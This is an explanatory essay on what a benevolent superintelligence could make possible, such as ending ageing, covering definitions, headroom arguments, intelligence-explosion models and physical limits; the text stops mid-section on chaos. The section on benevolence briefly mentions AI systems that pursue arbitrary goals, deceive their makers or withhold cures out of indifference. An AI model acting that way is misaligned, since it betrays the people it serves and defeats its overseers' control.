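# What a benevolent superintelligence could make possible, and how to state such claims precisely

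## What the claims say

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet, but philosophers, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have claimed that a benevolent one might cure every disease, stop ageing, or build objects atom by atom. Other writers, including some who fully expect machines to become more intelligent than people, reply that intelligence would achieve much less than this. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the wording, because people who appear to disagree about ageing, for example, are often answering different questions.

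The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic claim about ageing in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), writing that a superintelligence could give people an "indefinite lifespan". It could stop and reverse ageing with nanomedicine (medical devices on the scale of molecules), or it could offer to upload people by scanning their brains in fine detail and running the same minds on a computer. In conversation, people usually shorten this to "a benevolent superintelligence could end ageing", which is too vague to sensibly agree or disagree with. It doesn't specify how intelligent the system is, what equipment it starts with, or whether "could" means that physics allows the result or that patients alive today would live to see it.

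The figures in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) show that even "end ageing" covers life expectancies more than a thousand years apart. Healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries die at a rate of about 0.05–0.08% a year, mostly from external causes. If rejuvenation medicine held everyone's risk at 0.07% for good, remaining life expectancy would be one divided by the yearly risk, 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. It would be 2,000 years at 0.05% and 1,250 at 0.08%. About half of a population living at 0.07% risk would still die within 1,000 years. Bostrom also considers a far smaller gain, in which medicine adds 20 years to an average of 40 remaining and may not change the underlying processes of ageing.

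Conclusions can depend heavily on which of these meanings a speaker has in mind. Bostrom's simplest model calculates the highest risk of a fatal AI catastrophe people could accept before the gamble shortened their expected lives. That limit is 97% if success brings 1,400 years, but the same formula gives only about 33% if it brings 60. The two figures differ only because they assume different meanings of "end ageing". The gamble itself doesn't arise here, since we assume the superintelligence is benevolent.

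### How able is the system?

The mathematician I. J. Good opened the modern discussion in 1965 with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that the first would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His comparator, the person, group or machine against which one measures an ability, is a single very clever person.

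Bostrom's early definition makes the same comparison. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from getting on with people to making wise decisions and having original ideas in science. A chess computer doesn't qualify because it does only one thing. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they don't qualify either, because they are not single intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The definition is loosely worded, and the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) notes that Bostrom admits this about a similar version. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds a much more demanding sense, "strong" superintelligence, which is a level of intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's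 combined intellectual wherewithal".

The choice between these senses matters for the ageing claim. A mind somewhat better than every individual biologist could still be less capable than the field as a whole, which has not ended ageing. A mind far beyond all of humanity together is a more promising candidate, but anyone who relies on it has to argue that such a mind can exist.

The economist Glen Weyl uses the word differently, according to the Columbia Data Science Institute (2025). He sees superintelligence as already present in markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities. This is mostly a dispute about a word, and Bostrom's definition excludes such collectives. But Weyl's examples show that any new system has to improve on what organised groups of people can do, which a comparison with lone geniuses obscures.

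*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, builds that comparator into its definition of superintelligence. It starts from human-level AI, or AGI, which performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means outperforming 200,000 expert-years of work within one year.

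Fixing the experts' technology at 2010 keeps the human benchmark from moving as better tools make people more capable. Otherwise, in the extreme case, the experts could spend their decade building a superintelligence and then give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, on which a system counts only if adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its performance, but they kept the version with the experts.

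"Superintelligence" means a system that meets this bar, unless an author names another. The bar covers only cognitive work. If a treatment needs ten years of observation in patients, thinking ten times faster than the experts does not by itself cut that to one year.

### What benevolence settles

Calling a superintelligence benevolent means assuming that it wants what is good for people. I. J. Good's remark about the last invention included the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Assuming benevolence grants that condition in substance. It rules out a system that pursues some arbitrary goal (Bostrom's example is making as many paperclips as possible), deceives its makers, or withholds a cure out of indifference.

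The policy writer Dean Ball, in the 2026 essay *2023*, splits the problem of aligning an AI with human values into a technical question (can anyone make a neural network hold robustly to a given set of values?), a substantive one (which values?) and a social one (who decides?). Stipulating that a superintelligence is benevolent assumes that the technical question is solved and that the other two have answers, but it doesn't supply those answers. It leaves open, for example, whether a world without ageing is good for people, all things considered, who receives treatment first, and what happens to those who refuse it. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom holds that at least all humans should get a significant share of the benefits, and warns of a "false utopia" that people judge desirable now but in which they have irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

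Bostrom suggests that people could get help with such questions by asking the superintelligence to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. As he notes, this works to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. Many philosophers would dispute that it is.

Benevolence also restricts what a superintelligence may do. A system that cares about people would presumably not test drugs on them without consent, or force a treatment on a country that had voted against it. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new scientific and social knowledge will often require experiments on people or organisations, and that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments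 rapidly. If a society refused, a benevolent superintelligence would have to persuade people or wait, so in this respect it could bring about less than an indifferent one, which might ignore the refusal.

### Distinctions that disputes blur

A capability is what a system can bring about from a stated starting point, with stated resources and in a stated time. A conferred capability is something that people become able to do or have because a superintelligence supplied the knowledge, the tool or the service. A system may have a capability without conferring one on people. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls an engineer at a leading AI firm who suggested that human-level AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama had taught cases on this problem for a decade, including Hyderabad and Dhaka,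 as the companion essay *AI Can't Deal With the Real World* mentions. Engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, the finance minister has other priorities, and in many poor countries armed "water mafias" profit from the shortage.

The example shows that a design alone does not supply water, and by analogy that a formula for rejuvenation alone would not produce a population of healthy 120-year-olds. Fukuyama also concludes that a superintelligent machine could not overcome such obstacles, but that does not follow from the cases. Many cities got piped water despite similar opposition, and bargaining, financing and planning are cognitive tasks at which a superintelligence would by definition excel. Whether that would be enough to overcome the obstacles is a factual question.

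Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately blur the same line from the other side. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment, and that people owe their power far more to technology than to biology. In that sense, they say, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their pre-technological ancestors. They also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. But if the person in the comparison may use the very system being tested, the gap closes almost by definition. The 2010 clause in *From AGI to ASI* rules out this kind of comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant that in chess the human in a human-and-AI team can hardly do better than defer to the machine, which means the human contributes almost nothing to the team's superb play.

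Chess also shows the difference between doing something for people and changing their own abilities. Anyone with a phone can now find moves that would beat the world champion, but almost nobody has become a stronger player by doing so. Bostrom's 2003 list of benefits includes both. Eliminating disease and poverty would be a service to people, while the chance to "vastly increase our own intellectual and emotional capabilities" would let people change their own abilities.

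The ageing claim could describe two different outcomes. Patients might visit a clinic every few years to have accumulated damage repaired, or a single intervention might enable their bodies to do the repairs unaided. The two groups might have identical death rates for centuries, but if the clinics closed, the first group would start to age again. "People no longer age" accurately describes only the second group, while "people no longer need to die of old age" describes both as long as the clinics stay open.

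Finally, a superintelligence could have great power without being omnipotent. Ball, who doubts the grander claims, writes that "Intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence". Genewein and colleagues, who take rapid progress beyond human-level AI very seriously, say almost the same thing. Even Bostrom, in his expansive statement that a first superintelligence could bring about "almost any possible outcome", includes only possible outcomes. Critics often raise this point against believers, but both sides accept it. Genewein and colleagues list the known limits on any intelligence, from the speed of light to the time that experiments take, and observe that it is not readily clear from these limits whether a concrete feat such as "curing" ageing is achievable. Neither calling a system superintelligent nor denying that it is omnipotent therefore shows whether it can do a particular thing.

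### Possible, feasible, achieved

Once the system and the beneficiaries are clear, a claim can still have any of three strengths. A result is possible if physical law allows it. It is feasible if someone could reach it with given resources in a given time. It is achieved if someone has done it by a given date. Here is the ageing claim at each strength, with an illustrative budget, dates and thresholds.

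- Possible: no law of physics forbids a human body whose yearly risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old for centuries.
- Feasible: a superintelligence that starts with the laboratories, hospitals and knowledge of 2026, a trillion dollars and enough willing volunteers could develop, within 30 years, a treatment that keeps the risk at that level.
- Achieved: by the end of 2070, at least a million people over the age of 80 will have received such a treatment, and fewer than 0.1% of them will have died in the preceding year.

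Whatever people achieve must be feasible, and whatever is feasible must be possible, but not everything possible is feasible, and not everything feasible is achieved. The slowness of clinical trials is therefore relevant to the 2070 claim and perhaps to the 30-year claim, but not to what physics permits. Showing that physics permits an unageing body removes only one objection to the 2070 claim. That claim could also fail for reasons unrelated to medicine, such as nobody building a superintelligence in time or governments refusing to license what it invents. A forecaster who cares only about the system's ability would do better to count from the day the system exists.

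In a passage about computer chips, Bostrom's 1998 paper warns that studies of physical feasibility can show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and cannot show when. The 2026 paper is less careful. It describes regrown neurons, cancer treatments without side effects and arteries restored to youthful condition as prospects that become "realistic and imminent" with a superintelligence guiding science. "Realistic" is a claim about feasibility, but "imminent" is a claim about timing that gives no date, so no outcome could clearly refute it.

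Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to making a checkable claim. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* summarises it, powerful AI compresses a century of scientific progress into about a decade. This specifies how much progress occurs and how long it takes, but the claim is about the pace of research. It implies an end to ageing within that decade only if a century of ordinary research would have ended ageing.

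### Large gains and modest gains

Most writers on the subject lean towards one of two broad positions. People who expect large gains would say that disease, ageing and scarcity persist mainly because nobody yet knows how to overcome them, and that intelligence produces this knowledge. A superintelligence would do research with superhuman efficiency. It would probably quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, as Bostrom argued in 2003, and would apply the same ability to any obstacles to using its discoveries. People who hold this view would be surprised if the results resembled those of earlier inventions. People who expect modest gains may still think AI is important. Ball strongly suspects that machines more intelligent than people will arrive within a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. But they would say that intelligence is one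 input among several, and often not the scarce one. Nobody can deduce most of the interesting facts about cells or economies from first principles, so someone has to run experiments, and much of the practical knowledge inside organisations is unwritten. New technologies spread over decades because firms, habits and laws have to change with them. Fukuyama thinks the binding constraint on economic growth today is not a shortage of cognitive ability. There may also be less left to discover than the optimists suppose. The Economist's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* quotes a 2017 working paper by the economist Philippe Aghion and others, which likens researchers to fishermen: AI might solve a problem with the fishermen, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond".

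## Whether there is room far above human ability

People who expect large gains from a superintelligence usually rely on an argument from headroom. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. The argument has three premises:

1. Human brains are far from the best that minds can be.
2. In most fields that matter, better thinking goes on producing better results well past the human level.
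3. AI could keep improving until it is far past the human level.

If all three hold, a superintelligence could one day do much that people cannot, but this conclusion depends on some of them more than others.

The argument depends most on the second premise. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so a superintelligence would do no better against a careful opponent than a bright child would. If medicine were like that, a superintelligence could not improve on human doctors. The first premise only needs to be true in quite a weak sense. A superintelligence has to outperform large groups of experts, and a great many fast copies of a fairly ordinary mind might do that, so nobody has to show that there are thoughts no human could have.

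Claims about superintelligence depend on the third premise to different degrees. A claim about what a superintelligence *could* do already assumes that one exists, so it needs no theory of how it came about. A claim that a superintelligence will have ended ageing by 2070 does require AI to keep improving until it becomes superintelligent, though the improvement may be slow and steady. Only a claim of sudden arrival, say within months of human-level AI, requires what I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines at an ever faster rate. Critics often argue against the explosion, and their arguments may not rule out slower improvement.

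### Are human brains near the limit?

Evolution shaped the human brain under constraints that have little to do with how useful intelligence is. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* lists several. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. Brains use a lot of energy, which limits the number of cells. Neurons pass signals slowly, and the channels that carry those signals are somewhat unreliable. As a brain gains neurons, wiring takes up a growing share of its volume. It would be quite a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level these constraints allow.

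Sotala concedes that returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along, but not by enough to stop greater intelligence from evolving. So the argument only removes a reason for thinking that people already perform as well as any system could. It does not show how much better a system could do. The comparison with chimpanzees adds a little more, because the human brain is only about four times as large as theirs. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Sotala cites, infers from this that steady gains in intelligence do not always take exponentially more hardware. He also infers that a larger brain was not enough by itself, since evolution can enlarge a brain fairly quickly and humans would otherwise have evolved from apes in less time.

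Speed is the easiest difference to quantify. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, conservatively assumes that a machine needs a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. A billion operations a second would then give a million spikes a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. A mind running at that speed would do about 27 years of thinking in a day.

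This estimate covers only the time a chain of steps would take on existing hardware. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. *If Anyone Builds It* reports no agreed figure for that computation, but argues that well over a thousand further steps in series would be surprising. The estimate also leaves out how many transistors and how much power a whole mind would need. It makes it hard to believe that human speed is a natural limit, but it is not a forecast.

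Speed is one of six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that Genewein and colleagues list. All six grow as computers become more powerful. The table shows each one beside its human equivalent.

| Advantage | In a digital system | In people |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Today's language models take in several books in seconds | One book takes hours |
| Internal processing speed | More computing power buys faster thinking, or more lines of thought at once | Neurons do not get faster |
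| Working memory and memorisation | Models already memorise large parts of the internet | People can hold only a few things in mind at once |
| Independence from the hardware | A system can move to a better computer, perhaps while running | A mind stays in its brain |
| Lossless copying | Operators can copy a system along with everything it has learned, then pause or restore the copies | Every new expert has to train from the beginning |
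| Sharing of experience | Identical copies can pool what they learn directly, as numerical adjustments to their networks | People have to talk, write and read |

Copying may be the most important of these in practice. Once an outstanding AI diagnostician has been trained, it can be run in as many copies as the available computers allow, while a hospital that trains an outstanding human diagnostician gets only one. Shared experience helps less than it seems to, because a system that only observes another's actions can lack the causal information it needs to act well itself. Genewein and colleagues also report a concern from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people are forced to form compact, deep models of the world because they take in and give out very little information compared with what their brains process. A machine that can exchange far more information might never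 need such models and so might never form them. Training on human writing seems to pass on at least some human abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least for collectives of AIs, which is the version of the first premise that the argument depends on.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argues that the whole comparison is confused because intelligence has many dimensions, so humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make squirrels smarter than people overall. Kelly adds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything would do each thing worse than a specialist.

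Kelly is probably right that there is no single ladder of intelligence, but the argument for room far above human ability doesn't need one. We can see that a ten-year-old outperforms a two-year-old at nearly every cognitive task without scoring either of them. The definition of superintelligence likewise requires only better performance at virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of AI instances as a single superintelligence, and those instances could handle trade-offs between abilities by specialising, as the departments of a university do. Kelly's objection is strong against claims that need a number, such as "a thousand times smarter than Einstein", which has no meaning unless the speaker says what they are counting.

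Another view is that machines would be better equipped than people but not smarter. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are already universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone could understand. A machine could then surpass them only in speed and memory, and people could acquire more of those too. Even if this is right, speed and memory matter a great deal to what a mind can do in practice. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causes and six steps, and notes that a modern aeroplane is already too complicated for any one person to comprehend. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, and find it hard to deny that together they would be a superintelligence.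 Deutsch's view would rule out truths that people could never understand, but it makes little difference to a patient whether the inventor of a drug was smarter than any human or had the equivalent of 10,000 years to work on it.

### Does more thought bring better results?

Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence* (2007) is a well-known defence of the second premise. Humans have no claws, armour or venom, and nobody looking only at their bodies would guess that they would one day build nuclear weapons and walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence produced both guns and money, which people forget when they say it is no match for either. He adds that these people are thinking of book-learning, although charm and leadership also depend on the brain.

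The essay makes a good case that the step from ape to human was worth a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about a step beyond human ability. People with roughly modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without reaching the Moon, so accumulated knowledge and tools must account for much of the difference between what apes and modern humans have achieved. Supporting the second premise requires evidence of how results depend on ability at today's level and above it, and that relationship probably varies from field to field.

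In 2017, Sotala looked for evidence on this question in research on human experts. Experts have learned which features of a situation matter, and they generally don't deliberate more than novices. In one of Klein's cases, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because the kitchen fire was too hot, too quiet and barely affected by water. Moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known was there. He couldn't say at the time what had alarmed him, and at first attributed it to extrasensory perception.

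Skill of this kind does not develop in every field. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Sotala reproduces, sorts professions by how well their experienced members perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters, physicists, accountants and livestock judges do well. Clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts do badly, and in such fields veterans may be little better than beginners. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never find out. Daniel Kahneman and Klein later agreed that skill also requires stable links between the available clues and what happens next. They thought that individual share prices and long-range political events have almost no such links.

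Political forecasting suggests that extra intelligence would be useful in the second group of professions too. In the Good Judgment Project, a tournament associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch, usually without special knowledge of the subject. The tournament scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.5. After a year the best participants, or "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. A year later the superforecasters scored 0.07, although scores from different years may partly reflect easier or harder questions. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. According to an unofficial report, they also beat intelligence analysts with access to secret data by about 30%.

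So there was still plenty of room for improvement in a field where most professionals do badly. The tournament also gave its forecasters precise questions and regular scores, which analysts rarely get, so better feedback may explain part of the gain. Similarly, weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory they could use to decide which measurements to take. Sotala reasonably concludes that whether a field is predictable depends partly on who is trying to predict it. The accuracy of even good political forecasts falls towards chance three to five years ahead, so there are limits, but people may not be close to them in most fields.

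Differences in ability also matter among very able people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 of them, mostly from the top 1% by ability. About 1% of the general population has earned a patent. Among the study's participants, Sotala reports, the figure was 3.8% for the lowest quarter of the top 1%, 7.5% for the highest quarter, and 19% for a separate group selected at one in 10,000. In the lowest quarter, 0.4% earned tenure at one of the top 50 American universities, compared with 3% in the highest. The tenure figures are weak evidence, because universities have a limited number of posts and a cleverer candidate may displace another. Patents are better evidence, though motivation and schooling could explain some of the difference. All of these people are human, so evidence from above the human range has to come from machines, which are far better than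 anyone at chess and have begun to settle famous open problems in mathematics.

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that the world has much left to discover. Imagine a world that contains only a table and a box of toy blocks, where the inhabitants have already built every tower, bridge and arch worth building. A superintelligence would surpass them on any test of intelligence and might plan a tower faster, but it could not build a taller one, so its arrival would make almost no difference to them.

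The example is coherent, and parts of the real world resemble it. No amount of thought is likely to improve much on the way people tie their shoelaces, for instance. But the inhabitants of the toy world would have good evidence that they were finished. None of their projects would fail for reasons they did not understand, and they would never find a structure they could not copy. In the real world of 2026, patients die of diseases that nobody fully understands, and living cells routinely build structures that no factory can make. The real world also has about a hundred kinds of block, the chemical elements, and people have tried only a tiny fraction of their combinations.

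These facts show that better results are possible. It is harder to say how much of that improvement better thinking could achieve, since in many fields somebody has to run slow experiments to learn which combinations work. Sotala expects an AI to master mathematics and software security largely from existing material, much as chess players learn by guessing the next move in published games, but thinks physics would probably need new experiments. The second premise therefore holds in some fields but not others, and nobody has counted how many. A claim about ageing requires it to hold only in the relevant biology and medicine.

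### Could AI keep improving past the human level?

The simplest reason to expect further progress is that AI developers get more from their computers every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computing. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. Spending may not keep growing this fast, but even if it stays flat, they expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. It is much less certain how much ability the extra computing would add, because each equal step in ability might take ten times as much computing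 as the last.

The other reason is that AI can help to improve AI. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation that many recent models of this process share:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's ability on some measure, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r. The table shows how long the first three doublings take if A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

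| r | Shape of growth | First three doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 12, 24, 48 |
| ½ | Faster than a line, slower than exponential | 10, 14, 20 |
| 1 | Exponential | 8.3, 8.3, 8.3 |
| 2 | Infinite after 12 months | 6, 3, 1.5 |

If the value is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the curve becomes vertical at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone expects real ability to become infinite, and the modellers take the equation to describe part of the growth.

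Some models derive r from the economics of research. If A is the efficiency of AI software and the stock of computers stays fixed, more efficient software means more AI researchers, and r = 1 + λ − β. Here λ is 1 if twice as many researchers achieve twice as much, and lower if they get in each other's way, while β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. So r exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that no one has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence itself.

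In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that growth of this kind will not last. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that their growth would then accelerate for long enough to carry them orders of magnitude beyond it. His main evidence is that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies put in far more labour and money.

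This is a serious problem for Bostrom's 2014 model of the explosion, which divides the effort put into improving a system by the difficulty of improving it. If a system twice as able contributes twice the effort and the difficulty stays the same, then r is 1 and growth is only exponential. Bostrom reaches r = 2 by supposing that the difficulty falls as the system improves. His evidence is that computing capacity used to double about every 18 months with what he assumes was roughly constant effort. But Thorstad shows that the effort was not constant, so the same history suggests that the difficulty was rising. Thorstad also warns about extending such curves, citing a 1960 model that fitted past population growth to a hyperbola and projected an infinite human population in 2026.

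Thorstad is right that AI researchers would face the same shortage of easy ideas as human ones. But unlike human researchers, they could become far more numerous within a few years. That would be enough if λ exceeds β, but nobody has measured either well enough to tell. Thorstad also allows that falling research productivity may be no great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom he criticizes, had in mind a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Outperforming tens of thousands of experts is a much lower bar, so Thorstad's objection may not apply to it.

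Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but it would be odd to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. A survey he cites found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player whose rating rises linearly has exponentially improving odds against a fixed opponent. Neither description is more correct than the other, which weakens the argument that progress has been slow and, equally, any argument that it has been explosive.

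His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. A bottleneck is an input other than intelligence that limits how fast a whole process can go. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process goes only ten times faster. That would rule out an explosion, but research at ten times the human pace would still make a decade of progress every year.

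Ord's own results, published in August 2026, also make a true singularity less likely, but for a different reason. Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, although the equation with A^r gives the opposite impression. For example, if the rate of improvement is A × log A, ability grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their community grows.

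AI improves in cycles. A system helps to design its successor, engineers train the successor, and the successor helps with the next design. If every cycle takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so ability cannot become infinite by any date, however large the gains. A singularity, in which ability does become infinite by some date, is possible only if the cycles keep getting shorter, and quickly enough. Infinitely many cycles fit into one year if they take a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on, but not if they take a half, a third, a quarter and so on, because the total time then grows without limit. If cycles shrink fast enough, even a small fixed gain in each one would produce a singularity.

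Ord thinks it very unlikely that the important cycles can shrink towards zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a new training method takes months and a successor to today's chip-making machines can take decades. He finds it plausible that progress will start out exponential at a human pace, accelerate as AI shortens the cycle, settle into a much faster exponential when the cycle can shrink no further, and finally level off. The accelerating stage would look like the start of a singularity, so growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after does not show that a singularity is coming.

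The level at which AI ability stops growing matters more to the argument from headroom than how fast it gets there. Ord lists several places where growth could stop. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and would lose games that are stacked against it. A reasoner with the energy of one star might fall short of one with a galaxy's. Well below those limits, there may be a best possible silicon chip and a best possible neural network. AI may be unable to learn some skills from the available data, because a lot of know-how never gets written down. Progress could stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began the process.

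AI will stop improving at the lowest of these limits that nobody finds a way around, and nobody knows where that is. The limits on perfect reasoning are almost certainly far above human ability. The limits of silicon or neural networks might be closer to it, but engineers could switch to another technology. Data seems to be the most serious constraint. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing. Human experts seem to face a similar constraint, since they too fail to improve without clear feedback. The third premise is therefore safer for fields like mathematics and programming than for fields where success is hard to recognise.

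AI research is partly a field of the safer kind, and AI already speeds some of it up. Genewein and colleagues mention faster coding, automated searches for better network designs and help with chip design. But they expect that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed will need ever larger experiments and will have to wait for the results. Better chips also have to be manufactured, and there is a limit to how much anyone can speed that up.

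The parts of research that AI cannot speed up limit how much faster research can go overall. If AI eliminated half the time research takes and the rest stayed the same, research would go roughly twice as fast. To make it go ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate about nine-tenths of the time, including much of the waiting.

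## Limits set by physics, chaos and mathematics

Some limits hold for any mind. They come from the laws of physics, the way small errors grow in chaotic systems, and theorems about what computers can calculate. But a limit makes little practical difference unless it is fairly close to what people can already do.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes two kinds of task that leave little room to do better than humans. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Heninger and Johnson investigate the second kind, where the ceiling on performance is low. They imagine a system with as much intelligence, memory and computing power as physical law allows. Any ceiling that holds for this system also holds for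 weaker ones.

### Physics

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. A message therefore needs at least 67 milliseconds to follow the Earth's surface to the opposite side of the planet. People hardly notice such a delay, but it would be like 11 minutes to a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, the speed that *If Anyone Builds It* estimates. A superintelligence with parts on several continents would have to work like colleagues who send each other letters. Inside a data centre 300 metres across, a signal at light speed takes a microsecond. For such a mind, that would be like 10 milliseconds for a person, which is about how long signals take to cross a human brain.

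Computing also needs energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0. This halves the number of states the memory could be in, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. At room temperature the minimum heat released is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

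A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at Landauer's minimum. Roughly 10¹⁴ signals a second cross its synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each signal counts as one bit, the brain uses about 70 million times the minimum energy, though a signal may do the work of more than one bit. A very large data centre draws a gigawatt, as much as 50 million brains. Its chips use about half a trillionth of a joule for each operation on 16-bit numbers. Such an operation may erase hundreds or thousands of bits, so the chips probably use between 100,000 and a million times the minimum. Engineers could in principle go below Landauer's minimum by designing computers that avoid erasing bits.

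Two other limits concern speed and storage. Hans Bremermann estimated the fastest possible computation by dividing the energy equivalent of a computer's whole mass by Planck's constant, h. Jacob Bekenstein found the maximum information that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold. The table compares these limits with rough figures for a brain and a gigawatt data centre.

| Limit | Formula | Value | Brain | Data centre |
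|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer: energy per erased bit | kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal | 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation |
| Bremermann: bits per second for each kilogram | c²/h | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁴ signals per second in total | 2 × 10²¹ operations per second in total |
| Bekenstein: bits stored | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 2.6 × 10⁴² for a sphere with a brain's size and mass | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁰ |

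Bremermann's and Bekenstein's limits are so remote that they are almost useless for predicting what anyone will build. Landauer's limit is closer, but it still leaves room for large improvements.

None of these limits seems to be an obstacle to ending ageing. The energy needed for processing information about a body is clearly not the problem. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and erasing one bit for each atom at Landauer's minimum would take 20 megajoules, about two days' worth of food. Collecting a record of every atom would be far harder than erasing it, but nobody proposes to treat ageing that way.

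### Chaos

Chaos can produce a much lower ceiling. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially as you look further ahead. If the error starts at ε₀ and grows at a rate λ, it reaches the largest error you can tolerate, Δ, after a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀)

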